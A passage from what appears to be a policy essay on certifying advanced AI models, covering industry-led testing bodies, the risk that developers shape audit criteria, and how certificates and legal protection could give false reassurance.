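Large firms could also influence the criteria. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Such a body would have the expertise and access that outside testers lack, but its founders could choose criteria that suit their own products. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI blueprint for federal rules gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the measurements, thresholds and assessors. ARI would accept private assessors only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail.

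Another objection is that certificates could give false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and a certificate from a shallow audit might make customers less careful than no certificate. Legal protection would make this worse, because a developer that had learned to pass the test could be harder to sue when its model caused harm. A certificate should therefore specify the version tested, the depth of the audit, the risks it left out and the expiry date. If legislators offer legal protection, a developer should lose it for any failure it knew about and did not report.
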